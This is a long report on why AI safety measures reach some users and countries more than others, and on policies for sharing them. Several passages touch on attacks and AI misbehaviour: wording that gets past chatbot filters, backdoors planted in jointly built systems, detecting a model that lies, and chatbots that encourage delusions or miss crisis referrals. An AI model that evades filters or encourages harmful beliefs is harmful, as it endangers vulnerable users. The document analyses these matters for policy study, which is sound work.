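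OpenAI says that it filters unsafe answers more strictly for people who are not logged in. This can be consistent with the study, because the filter is for answers that break the rules the model learned in training, and a reply that encourages a man to lead humanity on behalf of a cosmic council may not break those rules.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of model matters more than the price. *Between Help and Harm* tested how five models handled mental health crises and found that GPT-5 nano was significantly safer than GPT-4o mini. Both models are compact and cheap to run, so a developer can improve safety without moving users to an expensive model.

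In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), researchers gave five models the same conversation with a user who increasingly believed that reality was a computer simulation. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the riskiest responses, which leaves GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as the safer two. Few people choosing a chatbot would know this, and someone losing touch with reality would have difficulty finding out.

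Only one study, of one company's products, provides evidence that price causes a gap in protection. If free users do get weaker protection, poorer people would bear more of the harm, and JAMA Network noted that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among them.

### Models that people run themselves

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets one layer of protection, its training to refuse harmful requests, but not the developer's filters, account controls or monitoring. The share of harmful requests that succeed is

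*u* × *m*

where *u* is the share that the trained model answers and *m* is the share of those answers that the filter misses. Without a filter, *m* is 100%. The figures in the table are invented to show how the layers interact.

| Set-up | The model answers (*u*) | The filter misses (*m*) | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, developer's product | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Kiswahili, developer's product | 20% | 50% | 10% |
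| English, downloaded model | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Kiswahili, downloaded model | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Weaknesses in the model and the filter multiply. The model is twice as likely to fail in Kiswahili as in English, and the filter is two and a half times as likely, so the product is five times as likely to fail. Using the model outside the product, without the filter, multiplies the failure rate by five in English but only by two in Kiswahili, because the filter catches a larger share of the model's failures in English.

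A model also does not change after it is downloaded. A developer that discovers its chatbot encourages delusions can change the hosted version for everyone at once, but it cannot update copies on other people's computers. Whoever runs a copy has to notice the problem and install a newer version.

Some people knowingly use models without the usual safety filters. A lawyer may run one on a laptop to keep clients' documents private, and can judge the risk. A patient whose clinic runs the same model did not choose it and may not know that the filters are missing. The clinic may have picked the model because it was free, in which case price is the underlying cause of the patient's lack of protection. The clinic could add a filter, but it would need someone who knew how and could check that the filter worked in the local language. Whether developers should release such models at all is a separate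 dispute.

### Teenagers and age checks

Teenagers are the clearest case of users being deliberately treated differently. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026), which limits content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and other subjects, and can alert a linked parent in some high-risk situations. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT applies to an account, rather than a separate model.

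These protections work only if ChatGPT recognises a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers how old the account is, when its owner uses it and what they talk about. Adjusting any such system to catch more teenagers also makes it flag more adults by mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers. A strict setting might catch 90 of them but also flag 90 adults, while a lenient one might catch 60 and flag only 9 adults. OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when it is unsure. Adults who are flagged can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, depending on the country, which is harder for people without identity documents.

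Age prediction can both help and hurt OpenAI commercially. The company shows no ads in accounts it treats as under 18, so a strict setting that places more users in this group can cost it revenue. But The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the company also wanted to allow adults some previously restricted content, which first required telling them apart from children.

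The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found large gaps between the promised product and the actual one. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children. It tested ChatGPT shortly before the launch and again afterwards with the same prompts, using more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health cases that called for it. The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

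Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI had said that anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 automatically gets the teen version. It may have meant the age given at registration, but few parents would read the promise that way. A real teenager's account might still be switched eventually, because months of homework questions may be better evidence of age than test conversations, even ones repeated over many days. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it rates, but says they have no influence over its results.

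Giving teenagers extra protection is a deliberate choice that is easy to defend. The failures in delivering it look more like neglect, since the company could have found the missing alert about suicide by running the same test before the launch.

### The state lawsuits

A week after that assessment, on October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it. The states claim that OpenAI could foresee the harm and undermined safety in pursuit of profit.

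OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Fortune notes that the allegations may all concern events before the teen version appeared in August. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's results partly support this.

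The states are suing under consumer protection laws, and a central claim is that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT. This approach suits a company that has advertised its safeguards, but it would probably work less well against a developer that promised nothing, such as one that publishes an open-weight model with a warning that people use it at their own risk. Lawsuits like these might therefore help users of the least protected products the least.

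OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has an obvious interest in sharing the burden, but the argument has some merit. If strict protections drive teenagers to a competitor's chatbot, the careful company loses users and the teenagers are no safer. Meta made a similar appeal in August, after an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state required it, but not its competitors, to strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

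## Arguments for limiting what is shared

Sharing every safety measure with everyone would remove much of the inequality in testing, cyber defence and user protection, but it could also do harm. Some safety research makes AI models more capable, and some helps attackers. People may take more risks with a technology when it is safer, and a company that has to give its inventions away has less reason to invent. Each argument is much stronger for some measures than for others.

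### Safety research that makes models more capable

Training AI on people's judgements made chatbots less harmful and much more useful. Blomquist and colleagues call the general problem a "safety-capability paradox", because safety measures often need advanced technical abilities and may also produce them. A government that fears a rival's AI more than it fears accidents might refuse to share research that would make both countries safer.

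They list some kinds of safety work that developers can separate from capability research and some that they cannot.

| Separable | Entangled |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) |
| Test procedures and evaluation frameworks | Evaluations that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident-response plans and documentation standards | Reliability improvements, which also improve performance |
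| Tools for auditing and explaining what a model does | Methods for supervising AI at tasks too hard for people to check |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Evaluations appear in both columns. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is just as hard to classify. Blomquist and colleagues warn that it could make riskier applications possible, but later list interpretability tools among the work that can credibly be separated. A research field's name is therefore a poor guide to what is safe to share. For example, a tool that detects when a model is lying mostly helps people supervise it, while a tool that shows why the model fails at arithmetic helps anyone who wants to improve it.

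*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of rivals such as the United States and China working together. Joint research could make everyone's AI more capable, help one rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or let a partner do deliberate harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). The table gives an example of each area covered in the paper, with a risk and a way to reduce it.

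| Area | Example | A risk | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself | Use checks that don't depend on the details of the hardware |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push for rules that favour their own companies | Cover only what all parties already know |
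| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses the chips to build something harmful | Share testing software instead |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | A rival learns how to get more out of its models | Test for false or biased content instead |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but they do not rule out infrastructure or evaluations. Their example of a sensitive testing technique is telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators can use it to learn the most a model can do, and some developers have since built it into their products. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk-management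 protocols or incident reporting.

But sharing safety work often adds little to a rival's capabilities, and that gain should be weighed against the gain in safety. Much of the work in the left-hand column would barely help a rival build a better model. American and Chinese scientists also share a great deal already. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair, and China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Secrecy protects a lead only if the rival lacks the technique and would need a long time to find it.

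### Publication that helps attackers

How much a publication helps attackers depends on what it contains.

| What is public | What an attacker learns | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A method, such as how to train a filter | How the defence works in general | Build it into their own products |
| A test, such as questions about making a pathogen | Which steps matter, and a way to measure progress | Compare models, until the questions leak into training data |
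| A specific weakness, such as wording that gets past a filter | An attack that works today | Fix it, if they control the model |

The methods behind a safety measure are usually the safest part to publish. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked, as long as the key was secret. Similarly, a filter is weak if it fails as soon as attackers learn its design, and outsiders who can study the design may find its faults before attackers do. The comparison is imperfect, because no AI safeguard yet withstands attackers as well as a good cipher does. A developer may therefore have reason to publish its filter's design but not the exact training examples.

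Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a system with that ability. A test of whether a chatbot gives biased answers carries little of this risk. Early experiments suggest that evaluators can run even sensitive tests in a secure environment without revealing the questions.

Attackers can use a specific weakness as soon as they learn of it, so the order in which people hear about it matters most. If a researcher finds wording that gets past one chatbot's filter, the same wording may work on other companies' chatbots. Telling only the first developer would leave the others exposed, so the researcher should tell every affected developer privately before publishing, as with software flaws. Private warning doesn't work for open-weight models, since nobody can fix the copies already downloaded.

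### Safer technology and greater risk-taking

Suppose a system has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident each time someone deploys it, and a new safety method cuts this to 2%. If the lower risk persuades developers to deploy the system three times instead of once, the chance of at least one accident becomes

1 − 0.98³ = 0.059

or about 5.9%. The method works, but accidents have become more likely. Economists call this risk compensation.

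With two deployments the chance would be 3.96%, almost the same as before. As long as the chances are small, the total risk rises only if the number of deployments grows by a larger factor than the risk of each one falls. For three deployments together to be as safe as one used to be, the method would have to cut the risk of each to about 1.35%.

Whether deployments increase depends on what was holding developers back. In the next example, a developer would lose 100 if an accident happened. A cautious developer expects to gain 3 from deploying the system, and a determined one expects to gain 5.

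| Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Cautious developer | Determined developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | Waits, so the risk is zero | Deploys, at a risk of 4% |
| 2% | 2 | Deploys, at a risk of 2% | Deploys, at a risk of 2% |

The safety method raises the risk from the cautious developer and halves the risk from the determined one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds the same pattern in a model of two states racing to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. If one state wins without a disaster, it loses nothing and the other loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

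In one calculation, *e* is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Neither state deploys the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed. Both always deploy it if that chance is below about 17%. Reducing the chance from 21% to just under 17% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would start deploying that version. Once both are deploying it, any further safety improvement lowers the total risk.

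Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already more willing to deploy dangerous technology. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in their model. They use fully autonomous weapons as an example of how a safety improvement could backfire. Major militaries have held back from using these weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident, and a modest safety improvement might persuade them to go ahead while the weapons were still dangerous.

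Companies already release new chatbots every few months, so a better safeguard is unlikely to cause many extra releases. It might still encourage riskier uses, such as letting an AI agent run a company's payments unsupervised.

Risk compensation is a better argument for controlling deployment than for keeping safety methods secret. If three deployments are too many, a government can limit them and still let developers use the method. The extra deployments may also be worth having. Three hospitals with a useful system and a combined accident risk of 5.9% could be better off than one hospital with a risk of 4% and two with no system. The case for limits is strongest when the developer gets the benefits and accidents would harm everyone else. Stafford and colleagues do not oppose sharing safety research in general, but suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it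 reduces the risk substantially.

Withholding research can also make a race more dangerous. In one model, a state that is behind cuts corners when enmity is high and it still has a reasonable chance of winning, but becomes more careful if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it gives some reason to doubt that keeping a rival behind always makes the world safer.

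### Compulsory sharing and the incentive to invent

Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good could discourage private research, because companies would be expected to share their results while paying all the costs. Letting companies keep their results secret for a limited time, like the term of a patent, could preserve some of the incentive to invent.

Suppose a method costs a company $10 million to develop and saves it $8 million by reducing accidents. Keeping the method secret would also bring in customers worth $1.5 million a year. If the law required immediate publication, the company would lose $2 million by developing the method, so it wouldn't develop it. If the law allowed two years of secrecy, the company would get back $11 million on the $10 million it spent, and everyone else would have the method after two years. The shortest delay that lets the company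 break even is 16 months.

A regulator could not calculate the right delay for each method, because only the company knows what its customers are worth. A single delay for all methods would be too long for some and too short for others. Companies might also respond by describing fewer of their discoveries as safety methods.

The argument that secrecy encourages invention is weakest for methods that prevent worldwide catastrophe, because keeping them secret earns the inventor little. Two years is also a long time to leave other developers without such methods. The argument is much stronger for safeguards that customers pay for, because a developer may have little reason to invest in them unless it can stay ahead of its competitors for a while.

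### Nuclear locks and rival states

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited if no Soviet officer could start a war alone, and Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The locks also did not make a weapon more powerful.

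Later transfers were harder. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes much of the difference to the complexity of the technology. A government can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, but a complex system depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Experts have to share it by working side by side, which takes trust and may expose other secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists built this kind of trust in the 1990s while working together to secure nuclear material.

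In the same decade, the United States turned down a Chinese request for the locks. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. Pakistani officials feared that an American device might contain a hidden off switch. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same fear about AI, that a partner might plant a backdoor in a jointly built system. They suggest developing such systems openly and paying people to find flaws.

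For AI, the precedent supports sharing ideas that a rival can apply alone. A government could explain how to design a shutdown mechanism without sending engineers or revealing its own models. Helping a rival install safeguards in its most advanced system would require much closer contact. RAND adds that years of meetings between experts can make later cooperation possible. Such contacts are now fragile even in the nuclear field. The nuclear-risk nonprofit NTI (2026) says that strategic competition has derailed official US-China cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met in July 2026, at a centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

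### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models. Its release prompted dozens of companies to urge the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

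*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length from a letter that argues for openness on safety grounds. The letter argues that closed models can be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Many researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards.

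Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), he supported three other measures: keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stopping companies from copying rivals' models through industrial-scale training on their output, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

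Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but thinks restrictions may favour large companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

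Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Quartz, 2026). Such models fit the economist's definition, but non-excludability also makes a dangerous open-weight model hard to control, because the developer cannot keep attackers from using it.

Safety researchers need access to models' weights (their trained parameters), although weights are not themselves a safety measure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a big problem for research. This is a good reason to keep capable models open for study, but a weaker reason to release one that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because researchers can learn a great deal from less dangerous models.

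Tests could settle part of the factual disagreement, such as whether a particular model gives real help with weapons. Testing before release makes sense because a developer can delay publishing a model but can't take it back afterward. However, an American testing rule would not stop a Chinese developer from putting a model online, and small developers would struggle to find specialists to test theirs.

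### Public alignment and private capabilities

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that governments publish their methods for controlling AI but keep secret whatever makes it more powerful. If the United States found a better way to detect when a model is deceiving people, for example, it would publish the code, training procedure and tests. Rival countries would then be less likely to lose control of their own systems, and the United States would keep its lead in capability.

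The essay says that sharing alignment methods gives up no strategic advantage, but it acknowledges that some of them also improve capability. For those, it proposes removing the revealing details or accepting a small loss. Even a pure alignment method can have military value, since an army will use an AI system more widely if the system reliably follows orders. Publishing every test would also make some tests useless.

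The proposal can still be a good bargain. In terms of the costs that Stafford and colleagues use, a state gains by sharing a method if

Δ*d* > *e* × Δ*l*

where Δ*d* is the fall in the chance of a disaster, Δ*l* is the rise in the state's chance of losing the race, and *e* is again the enmity between the rivals. Suppose sharing lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. If *e* is 0.3, the state should accept up to about 17 points more risk of losing. If *e* is 0.6, it should accept only about 8.

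States are least willing to share a safety method when enmity is high, which is also when one is most likely to reduce the total risk. The essay predicts that government agencies will refuse to share unless legislatures compel them. It proposes international inspections and an independent authority to decide what counts as an alignment method. A rival government would have to believe that nothing important had been left out of what was shared.

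Sharing can also be conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Such a pact partly avoids the problem of risk compensation, because the recipient also agrees to limit what it builds. But a state that has already published everything has nothing to offer in exchange.

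### What to publish, share or keep secret

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive safety research through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles while protecting the technical details. The four arguments support a three-level scheme.

| Level | What belongs there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published | General safety methods, testing software, incident-report formats, shutdown designs, weaknesses that developers have fixed | Many people can use them, and they give attackers or rivals little help |
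| Shared with vetted parties | Test questions in use, unfixed weaknesses, methods that also raise capability, powerful cyber models such as those in Project Glasswing | The recipients can act on them, but wider release could do harm |
| Secret | Instructions for making weapons, the security arrangements around a model's parameters, ways to exploit weaknesses that nobody can yet repair | They would help attackers much more than defenders |

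One safeguard can involve all three levels. A developer with a new filter against nerve-agent instructions could publish the filter's general design and how often it fails. It could share the test questions with other developers and AI safety institutes, which would use them to check their own models. Only the few specialists who grade the results would have the correct answers to the most dangerous questions.

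Material should move to a more open level of access as the danger of sharing it passes. A weakness can become public after developers have fixed it, and a test can become public after evaluators have replaced it. Each restriction needs a review date. Without one, material will stay secret because nobody has a reason to release it.

Deciding who assigns the levels is harder. A developer that wants to hoard a profitable safety method can say that publishing it would help attackers, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing the method. An AI safety institute could examine the method in confidence and reject weak claims. But a government institute may be too quick to agree to secrecy when the method would also help a rival country, so the developer's competitors abroad would have reason to distrust its decisions.

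## Policies for widening access

Four obstacles keep safety measures from people who could use them. A developer may keep a method secret, a hospital may not be able to afford a test, a ministry may have nobody who can run free software, and a company's lawyers may forbid its engineers from sharing findings with a competitor's engineers. Most policies remove only one or two of these obstacles, so a policy that helps a small developer in Berlin may not help a health ministry in Malawi.

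### A shared library of safety tools

The cheapest policy is to put existing safety tools where anyone can find them. Governments took a step towards this at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), recognises the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a platform for tools, tests and good practices "that all can access and adapt to their contexts". Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration describes the Commons as voluntary and non-binding, so no signatory has to contribute.

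A separate framework explains how the Commons should work. The Indian think tank CPPR describes it as an open, federated repository, which in software usually means that contributors keep their own material and the repository links to it. It would cover evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors volunteer. Countries can use what suits them without adopting common rules. By late February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, but the United States had not.

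Broad support for the New Delhi declaration may have depended on its wording. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted references to AI safety in the declarations of four successive summits. They found 15 in 2023, 14 in 2024, six in 2025 and none in the New Delhi declaration, which uses the phrase "secure and trusted AI" instead. The United States and Britain had declined to sign the 2025 statement.

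To gather material for the Commons, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, joined Mozilla, Mistral, the UK AI Security Institute and others in inviting submissions of open-source tools by March 31. The organisers observed that many existing tools are proprietary or require a lot of expertise. They planned to put the best submissions in an OECD catalogue and draw on them for the Commons.

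The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is active, and its 20 newest entries all date from the month to November 12. They include a test of how well models withstand jailbreaks, a data-protection checklist for companies in Qatar, and a bias checker for beginners. Sixteen of the 20 list a country of origin, and only one of those comes from outside the high-income countries. It is an Indian dataset of 10,000 examples, each pairing a harmful answer with a safe one, which its makers built from data that Anthropic had published.

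The OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. A ministry that wants to use one has to judge for itself whether the tool works, which takes the expertise the ministry is short of.

The Commons has produced less than the catalogue. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes the framework and a guidance note on AI governance but no repository. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026) lists a contribution to the Commons among its partnership's plans.

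India has built some of what a commons would need. In August, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that tests AI systems in Indian languages, accents and dialects, including for safety, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The platform has no stated link to the Commons. Two months later, a professor at another Indian Institute of Technology said India still lacked home-grown benchmarks, in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece from the same month, argues that the country lacks institutions too. If the Commons' own host has these gaps, poorer members will probably have larger ones.

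Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that open access alone doesn't make a commons, because large companies can take whatever volunteers produce and give nothing back. They want contributors to have a say in how a commons develops and to get some of the value it creates. They are writing about the declaration as a whole, which in their view contains no concrete commitment to open-source AI.

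By Samuelson's reasoning, a rich company that uses a safety tool for free takes nothing from other users, but they could all lose out later if the volunteers who maintain the tool give up. Chandrasekhar and Ávila mention two remedies. Some new licences require users to contribute money or infrastructure, which would make the tool more like a club good. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency instead uses public money to maintain open-source software, which keeps it open to everyone. The German approach looks better for safety tools, since required contributions would deter some of the users the Commons is meant to reach.

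### A public trust for safety data

Some useful resources do not exist yet, or exist only on a developer's servers. In 2023, Chan and colleagues proposed a public data trust, in which a board of trustees would manage a national collection of training data on the public's behalf. Commercial developers would pay a share of their revenue to use most of the data. The trust would also pay for safety data and publish it free for everyone.

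The trust would consult experts and communities about which data would make AI systems safer, then collect it or pay others to do so. Publishing the data would save other developers the cost of collecting their own and let outsiders look for mistakes, such as ratings that treat one dialect as ruder than another.

The money would come from royalties. If developers earned $100 billion a year from their models, a royalty of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough for ten datasets at $10 million each. But a developer could avoid the royalty by secretly gathering its own data from the web, so Chan and colleagues suggest three checks.

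1. The trust hides secret signatures in its data. Each is an unusual input paired with a particular reply, and a model that has trained on the data should give that reply.
2. The developer hands over copies of the model saved at several points during training. The trust repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that it gets nearly the same result.
3. The company that supplies the computing power confirms that the model on sale is the one the trust checked.

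The first check may not work. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether any method can produce signatures that a developer cannot find, that a model reliably learns, and that do not make the model worse. The second check is expensive, because repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original training.

The safety data needs none of these checks, because anyone may use it. The checks exist only to protect the income the trust earns from the rest of the collection. A government could therefore leave out the most difficult part of the proposal and pay for public safety data from taxes. Nobody appears to have set up a trust of this kind, and the smaller version would be much easier to start.

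The main objection to the full version is that developers may not need the trust. Chan and colleagues warned that AI models were getting better at producing training data, which would weaken the trust's bargaining position. They also feared that companies or governments would try to capture its board. The problem with the smaller version is that training a filter may require examples of the material it should block, and some of these are too dangerous to publish. The trust would need graded levels of sharing for them.

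### Free tools, grants and public testing

Britain's AI Security Institute supplies three kinds of help, each open to different people. The first is *Inspect*, free software that provides ready-made components for putting questions to a model, letting it use tools, holding a longer conversation with it and having another model grade the answers. Anyone may use Inspect and add to it. British taxpayers paid for it, and an additional user abroad costs them almost nothing.

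The second policy is to fund research. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. Its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Grant recipients can also get computing power, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, which lists Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several foundations among the backers. OpenAI added £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

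OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the first round. A common fund makes such gifts more attractive because it combines each donor's money with other people's. However, a developer that gives nothing can still free ride by reading the same papers. Under Tsoy's model, any public subsidy must also reach whichever party would still add safety data.

A smaller programme, the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, funds research on protecting infrastructure and services such as finance, health care and transport. It announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. This research is closer to a hospital's needs than most alignment research, but a hospital benefits only if somebody turns the findings into something it can use.

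The third kind of help is testing, which is rival. The institute's £66 million annual budget pays for its staff, who concentrate on the most capable models. A hospital can download Inspect, but it can't call on the institute to spend a week testing its triage chatbot.

A European Union programme comes closer to what the hospital needs. In 2023 the EU and its member states began funding testing and experimentation facilities for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, with a budget of about €220 million over five years. Companies can try out products there under realistic conditions, often at a reduced price. The facilities mainly serve product developers, so a hospital would benefit indirectly, by buying from a supplier that had used one.

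The usual objection to public testing is that governments would be doing companies' work for them. A developer that would have paid for a test anyway doesn't need a free one. Public money does the most good where the findings help people who didn't pay for the test, as when ten hospitals use the same chatbot, or where the customer has no reason to buy a test, as with weapons. Governments could also charge large developers for testing and publish the results, so that the companies bear the cost and the findings become a public good.

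### What the law makes developers publish

Disclosure laws address secrecy by requiring developers to publish safety information at their own expense. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

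The EU's AI Act gives more information to officials than to the public. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give detailed technical documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their additional duties under the Act. Companies that sign it send the Office a safety report on each of these models. They publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

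Suppose a competitor wants to copy a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents.

| What the competitor needs | Do these laws make the developer publish it? |
|---|---|
| The knowledge that such a filter exists | Usually |
| How well it worked in tests | At most in summary |
| The examples used to train it | No |
| Its code and settings | No |
| What the engineers tried that failed | No |

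The competitor therefore cannot copy the filter from the published reports. California also lets developers black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe in general terms what they removed and why.

Even a summary can help, because competitors learn from it that an approach works. Suppose that reproducing the filter would cost a competitor $10 million and that a working filter would be worth $16 million to it. If the competitor sees only an even chance of success, the attempt is worth $8 million on average, so it doesn't try. If a published report then shows that the approach works, the attempt is worth the full $16 million and the competitor goes ahead. It still spends $10 million repeating work that someone else has already done.

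Legislators wrote these laws mainly to make developers answerable for their own risks, so it would be wrong to judge the laws as failed attempts to spread safety methods. A law requiring developers to publish whole methods would face the objections that publication helps attackers and weakens the incentive to invent. A more limited rule could require developers to show a method to an AI safety institute, which would decide who else should see it. Six companies have promised to hire auditors, who may see similar details, but competitors would learn from the audits only if someone published the findings.

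Voluntary promises can fill some gaps. Singh and colleagues describe how 13 developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, promised in New Delhi to strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. The promise addresses one of the clearest cases of users being neglected, but a health ministry choosing a chatbot for Kiswahili speakers would also need to see the test results.

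In a patent pledge, a patent owner promises not to sue people who use its inventions, usually on certain conditions. This removes a legal risk but does not reveal anything the owner keeps secret. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Intel, Microsoft and other companies let people use their patents for free to fight the disease. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively, a promise that covers its patents in general. No large AI developer is known to have made a pledge specifically for safety methods.

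Developers would give up little by pledging not to enforce their patents on safety methods, and the pledge would reassure small companies that cannot afford a lawsuit. But it would do little to widen access, because patents already describe those methods publicly, and the methods that competitors most lack are ones that developers have neither patented nor described.

### Sharing between competitors

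The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement addresses secrecy among a few companies by letting them warn one another about new attacks. The members bear the cost, and because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they would soon notice a company that received warnings but never shared any. Buchanan expected clubs to work under these conditions.

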